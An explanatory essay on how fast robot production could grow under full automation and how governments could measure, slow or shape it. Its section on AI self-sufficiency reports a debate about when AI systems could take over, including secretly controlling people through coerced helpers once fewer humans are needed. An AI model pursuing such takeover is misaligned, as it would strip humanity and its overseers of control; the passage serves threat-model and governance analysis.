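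A government could quickly come to rely much less on workers for its revenue. Suppose it collects 100 units of revenue, 70 of them from people's work. If machines raise total output tenfold and the government taxes the new output at the same rate, it collects 1,000 units. Even if workers still earn as much as before, they now supply 7% of the revenue, so a tax strike by all of them would hardly matter.

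Replacing soldiers with robots may matter even more. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and many uprisings have succeeded because soldiers refused. Robots under the ruler's control would lack the family ties to the crowd that can make soldiers refuse. Forethought adds that obedient AI could also replace the officials who run the government, so a small group staging a coup would need far fewer people to cooperate.

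Oil states also show that this outcome isn't inevitable. Norway has a great deal of oil and a stable democracy, because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. People who already have votes, courts and shares in the machines could use these to keep some control after their labour stopped being valuable. Winning them afterwards would be harder, because people could no longer threaten to strike.

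### AI systems that no longer need people

An AI system today depends on people much more than any ruler does. If everyone stopped work, power stations would fail, chips would wear out and the system would shut down. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, describes the end of this dependence in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She calls a group of AI systems self-sufficient if, together with its robots, mines, chip factories and power stations, it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died.

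An AI system that killed or disabled everyone before it became self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Until then, people can refuse to repair it, so a system that wanted power would have reason to keep them alive and cooperative. Self-sufficiency removes that protection against AI seizing control. It doesn't give an AI system a motive to harm anyone, but a system that had one would no longer need to hold back.

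AI systems' dependence on people gives people only partial protection. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, but still used force. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world while people still did essential physical work. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debates her in Asterisk, thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything.

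The number of people an AI system would need makes a large difference. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. An AI system would struggle to control that many people secretly, but if it needed only a few thousand, a small number of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, even if a mine in Chile needed a person for only 1% of the work, somebody would have to be there.

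Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

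The change would also be gradual. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence describes three milestones for any industry. At *adequacy*, machines can barely keep some production going without people. At *parity*, losing the machines would hurt production more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, production would rise if people left. Cotra expects militaries to be fully automated by the time the production of AI reaches supremacy, and says it would then be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. That conclusion assumes the systems would act together and no government had kept people in its chain of command.

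*The Industrial Explosion* notes that a faster industrial explosion would bring this point closer, because many ways for AI to take over require control of new physical infrastructure. By about the fourth year of full automation, the robots in Binder's model could do the work of more than 80 million people. By Cotra's guess, that would be roughly enough to replace everyone AI depends on today, if the robots were in the right places. Unless people deliberately kept some work for themselves, they might therefore be needed for only a few years after machines had learned every job.

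## What the speed implies for governance

A government may need several years to write a major law and bring it into force. Whether it can still influence an industrial explosion depends on how early it starts and how fast the machines multiply.

Suppose a government would start to worry if its country had ten million capable robots, and there are now 100,000. Getting from 1% of the worrying level to all of it takes

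log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings

That is 6.6 years if the number of robots doubles every year, 2.2 years if it doubles every four months, and less than seven months if it doubles every month. In general,

time left = doubling time × log₂(worrying level / current level)

For most of that time, the number of robots doesn't look serious. With yearly doubling, the country has only a million robots after 3.3 years, a tenth of the worrying level, and it adds the last five million in a single year.

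### How fast governments decide

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the main duties for high-risk AI now start on December 2, 2027, for systems that affect fundamental rights, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed these duties because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Even the earlier date is 6.6 years after the proposal, which is enough time for an ability that doubles every year to grow from 1% of a worrying level to the full level.

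Other decisions have been quicker. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and EU governments gave final approval in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. In the United States, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into robot imports on September 2, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), and President Trump announced his finding on October 28, 2026.

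| Decision | Time taken | Growth meanwhile if robots double every year | If they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to main high-risk duties | 6.6 years | 100 times | About a million times |
| US investigation of robot imports, from opening to finding | 14 months | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| EU postponement, from proposal to final vote | Just over 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |

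The postponement was quick partly because the EU had to finish before the old deadline, and delaying duties is easier than writing them. Executive agencies can act even faster. Binder mentions that the US government put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, days after its release. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises communications equipment, barred new foreign-made mobile robots one day after receiving the security findings behind the ban, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). But other agencies had already prepared those findings, and blocking a sale takes far less preparation than deciding how many robot factories a country should have.

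Quick decisions can also be worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the last century happens ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

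### What would give early warning

Governments lose more time if they rely on old statistics. If the number of robots doubles every year and a count comes out nine months after the date it describes, there are already 1.7 times as many robots as the count shows. The 2017 input-output tables behind Binder's calculations are much older, because the US Census Bureau runs the underlying survey only every five years and the tables then take years to build. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold in nine years.

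Total output would also give a late warning, since robots and machinery would multiply well before the whole economy had doubled. Six other measures would probably show a change earlier:

| What to watch | Who could measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Robots made per year | Industry federations, market researchers, customs offices | A robot that greets shoppers counts as much as one that welds |
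| Hours between human interventions | Robot operators, or a regulator that requires reports | Companies can pick easy jobs or define "intervention" narrowly |
| Output of precision gears and other scarce parts | Parts makers, customs offices | New designs may need fewer parts, and some robot makers produce their own |
| Orders for machine tools | Toolmakers and their trade associations | Car and weapons makers order the same tools |
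| Requests for large power connections | Grid operators | Many requests come from data centres or from projects that nobody ends up building |
| Share of robot production done by robots | Manufacturers and their suppliers | A factory without workers may buy its parts from factories full of them |

Figures for robot output are the easiest to find but one of the hardest to interpret. Published counts of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. Because the highest count is more than twice the lowest, production could suddenly double without anyone noticing until the counts agreed more closely.

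The number of robots is also a poor measure of what they can do. If Cotra is right that AI depends on tens of millions of people, about 20 million robots working around the clock might be enough to replace them. The world could have one per cent of that number, or 200,000 humanoids, around the end of 2027 if shipments grow as Denain and Rivière assume. Most of them would be unable to do the work, so reaching that number would mean little at the time. But a software update could later make them all much more useful at once, with no change in the count.

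The time between human interventions would help show whether this had happened. Suppose a million robots each need six minutes of a person's help every ten hours. At any moment, 10,000 people are busy helping. If the robots need that help only once every thousand hours, 100 people are enough. California already collects figures on how often people assist driverless taxis, and a government could require similar reports from factories and warehouses.

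Orders for gears, machine tools and power connections could give earlier warning than robot shipments, because companies need all three before they can make more robots. Customers order a machine tool months before they can use it, and they ask for a power connection before they open a factory. A jump in orders for just one could reflect an ordinary investment boom. If orders for all three rose several-fold in a year, and few came from data centres or weapons makers, an industrial explosion would be a more plausible explanation.

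The share of robot production done by robots comes closest to measuring whether machines are building machines, but a government would have to track it across the whole supply chain. Suppose a robot takes 100 hours of human work, 10 in final assembly and 90 at suppliers. If a company fully automated its assembly line, its factory could have no people in it, but human work per robot would have fallen by only 10%.

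Total human hours per robot would therefore be a better measure. Each time those hours fell by half, the same workforce could make twice as many robots. If they fell by half every year, a shortage of workers would no longer prevent robot production from doubling every year. Companies know how many hours their own staff work, but few know how many their suppliers' suppliers use, so a government would probably have to require reports from every company in the supply chain.

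Forecasts can change faster than any of these statistics. Denain and Rivière published questions about the future of robotics with Metaculus, a website where people make and update forecasts. A surprising demonstration could change those forecasts the same day, although a good video can mislead forecasters too.

### How governments could slow or shape the growth

A government could require a licence for every automated plant above a certain size, measured for instance by its power supply or by the number of robots it makes. The regulator could limit how many plants opened each year. Even in China, a large factory usually takes most of a year to build and is hard to hide, so the regulator would have time to act. But a company could avoid the rule by splitting one plant into twenty small ones or building it in another country. The regulator could prevent splitting by counting a company's total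 production, but governments would have to cooperate to stop companies from building elsewhere.

Controls on parts and chips work because everyone depends on a few suppliers. Advanced chips are the best target, because only ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. Precision gears currently limit robot production too, but a determined country could build its own gear factories much more easily.

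The United States already restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and keeps having to close gaps in the rules. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it announced on November 16, 2026 that chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, because Chinese companies could use American chips in overseas data centres. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

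Other countries can retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China has only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, that the suspension was due to end in late November, and that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rules. Export controls could slow one side's robot production while the other side's factories kept multiplying, so they would limit worldwide growth only if the main suppliers agreed to use them for that purpose.

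Security rules for remotely updated robots address a different danger, that someone could take over many machines at once. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* describes how someone gained access to as many as 7,000 robots in American homes. The Hacker News describes flaws that let researchers take control of several Unitree humanoid and quadruped models. An attack could also spread from one robot to others nearby over Bluetooth.

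A government could require makers to sign every update digitally, try it on a small part of the fleet first and give each robot an off switch that works without a network. These rules would stop many outside attackers, but they wouldn't stop a maker, or a government that controlled one, from sending a harmful update with a valid signature. Cutting off a distrusted maker's updates would leave robots already in use with their old flaws. For this reason the FCC lets makers of existing foreign models keep fixing them until at least January 1, 2029.

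Lawmakers could also agree on a limit in advance and have it take effect when a measurement reaches a threshold. For example, a law could stop new robot factories from opening once human hours per robot fell below a certain level, until parliament voted to allow more. This saves the years of drafting, but the government still needs time to check the figures and enforce the limit. The threshold therefore has to be well below the worrying level:

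threshold / worrying level = 2^(−response time / doubling time)

If the number of robots doubles every year and a response takes two years, the threshold for starting the response should be a quarter of the worrying level. If the number doubles every four months, the threshold should be 1.6% of that level. If it doubles every month, the threshold should be about one seventeen-millionth, which is less than one robot when the worrying level is ten million. Limits set in advance can therefore help when doublings take months or years, but if they take weeks, the limit has to be in force from the start.

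A threshold would also give companies a reason to manipulate the measurement, and they would lobby hardest just before the limit took effect. The EU set the start date of its rules for high-risk AI systems years ahead but still postponed them less than three months before they were due.

An international agreement could apply such limits to several countries at once. Satellites could find the mines, power lines and large factories, and inspectors could visit to count machines and read electricity meters. Inspecting software would be much harder, and a company could change what its robots do after the inspectors left. A plant that makes delivery robots can also make military ones.

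### What the rules of late 2026 cover

The EU's rules mainly address whether each product is safe. Its Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* explains that the 2026 amendment removed machinery and its AI safety components from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. Until then, the maker of a forklift with an AI-controlled emergency brake has no equivalent AI-specific duties. That gap matters for the safety of people near the forklift, but even the strictest version of these rules would set the same requirements for each forklift no matter how many were in use.

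China's policy is mainly to make more robots. In 2023 its industry ministry published a plan to mass-produce humanoids by 2025 and to have a secure supply chain for them by 2027. It has since set up a committee to write standards for humanoids. Common standards can make robots safer, but they can also speed up production because they make it easier to fit together parts from different suppliers.

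The American measures deal with security and foreign suppliers. The FCC's bar applies to new models of mobile robots from any foreign country, including many robot vacuums and lawnmowers. It leaves out drones, road vehicles and fixed industrial arms, though the arms would matter a great deal in an industrial explosion because much of the work would happen in factories. In the short run, the bar might slow the spread of humanoids in the United States, since Chinese companies make nearly all of them. But companies can apply for exceptions, and Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) notes that officials consider, among other factors, whether the applicant will build manufacturing capacity in the United States.

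The investigation that began in 2025 extends to many more of the machines that an automated economy would need. It falls under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*, the investigation covers laser cutters, industrial ovens and machine tools for cutting and welding.

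Trump found that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security but imposed no tariffs. He ordered trade talks, with a report due around April 26, 2027. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) lists reasons for the finding, including that the United States makes less of this equipment than it uses and leaves some of its factory capacity idle. Trump may also create a programme to encourage investment in American robot production, according to Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026). The investigation therefore deals with large-scale growth in robot production, but its purpose is to speed up that growth in the United States.

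American drone policy combines the same two aims. In August 2026 Trump announced tariffs of up to 100% on drones and their parts. Companies building new drone factories in the United States can import drones, parts and manufacturing equipment without paying those tariffs during construction, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs*.

The United States and China have also started to discuss AI risks. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on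 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi called for AI to stay under human control. If both armies kept such a promise, people would keep some power over the machines even after human soldiers were no longer needed. But one person approving thousands of robot attacks would be a much weaker check than thousands of soldiers who could refuse to take part.

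The incident channel still needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The same work could one day help them exchange figures on robots and factories, but the agreed texts cover only AI's risks and benefits and incident reporting.

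| Rule or policy | Status in late 2026 | Effect on growth at scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Main high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | None directly; concerns safety and rights |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | None directly; concerns product safety |
| Chinese humanoid plan and standards | Plan published in 2023, standards in development | Meant to increase production |
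| FCC bar on new foreign mobile robots | In force since July 2026 | May slow imports; favours American production |
| Section 232 robot investigation | Trade talks, no tariffs yet | Meant to increase American production |
| US–China AI dialogue | Agreed in September 2026 | None so far; concerns AI risks and incidents |

### Could countries agree to hold back?

Binder doubts that governments could hold back an automated economy for long. He argues that one could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots and the AI to run them. He concludes that someone would give in, because the temptation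 would never go away.

This is a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one against a limit that the largest economies kept for several years. If a small country with 1% of world output broke the limit and doubled its output every year, it would need 6.6 years to match what everyone else produces today, and it would first have to build the right industries. Other countries would have time to cut off its chip supply or start growing faster themselves. A country with a quarter of world output would need to double only 1.6 times to match the rest, so the agreement would depend mostly on the United States and China.

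Rivals have limited an industrial race before. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed on a maximum total tonnage of battleships for each country. Battleships are hard to hide, which helped the limits hold for more than a decade, until Japan withdrew. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the countries competed by building more of them. A limit on humanoid robots could similarly lead countries to build more drones or robot arms.

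The history of nuclear weapons is more encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A treaty with inspections helped, and so did American promises to defend allies. However, a country that limited its robots would give up the houses and hospitals they could build as well as the weapons, while a country that gives up the bomb loses little income. This makes Binder's point about temptation harder to answer.

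Binder estimates that an automated economy could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation. Halving its growth rate would roughly double the wait, and the poorest countries would lose the most. They would have good reason to reject a limit on growth designed by the richest countries.

A limit on factories would also become less stable if AI kept improving while it was in force. Suppose better designs cut the doubling time from a year to four months. A country that then broke the limit could expand its factories eightfold in a year instead of twofold, and its rivals would have much less time to respond. A lasting agreement would therefore have to cover AI development or chips as well as robots.

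Binder is probably right that restraint wouldn't last indefinitely. A limit lasting several years seems possible if the United States and China both wanted one and could check each other's factories. Their robot policies in 2026 don't suggest that either country wants one.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

One argument for waiting is that robots still need help with ordinary tasks, and nobody knows when, or if, full automation will arrive. A government that limited robots now could delay useful machines for years to prevent a problem that never came. It could also regulate the wrong thing. A law based on the number of humanoids, for instance, would miss an industrial explosion that relied mostly on robot arms and self-driving excavators. Early rules can also fail for practical reasons, as when the EU set a start date for duties before the standards existed.

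The case for acting early is that some options will not be available later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power have to come before AI progress speeds up, because afterwards a country that was clearly ahead would have little reason to give anything away. The paper also proposes keeping data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and removing bureaucratic obstacles that stop governments from using advanced AI. Better AI could help officials read factory reports and draft rules faster, but elections, court cases and talks between governments would still take time.

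Both arguments allow some measures now. Better figures on robot production would cost little to collect and would be useful even if growth stayed slow. Secure updates would protect people from hacked robots whether there were a million or a billion. A government could also give a regulator the power to license large automated plants but leave it unused until the evidence was stronger. Forbidding new plants would cost much more, and the evidence is currently too weak to justify it.

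How long a government can wait depends on how fast it can act as well as how fast the number of robots grows. In the example with ten million robots, suppose a government needed four years to pass a licensing law and start enforcing it. If the number of robots doubled every year, the government would have to begin when the country had about 600,000. If it doubled every four months, the government would have to begin at about 2,400.
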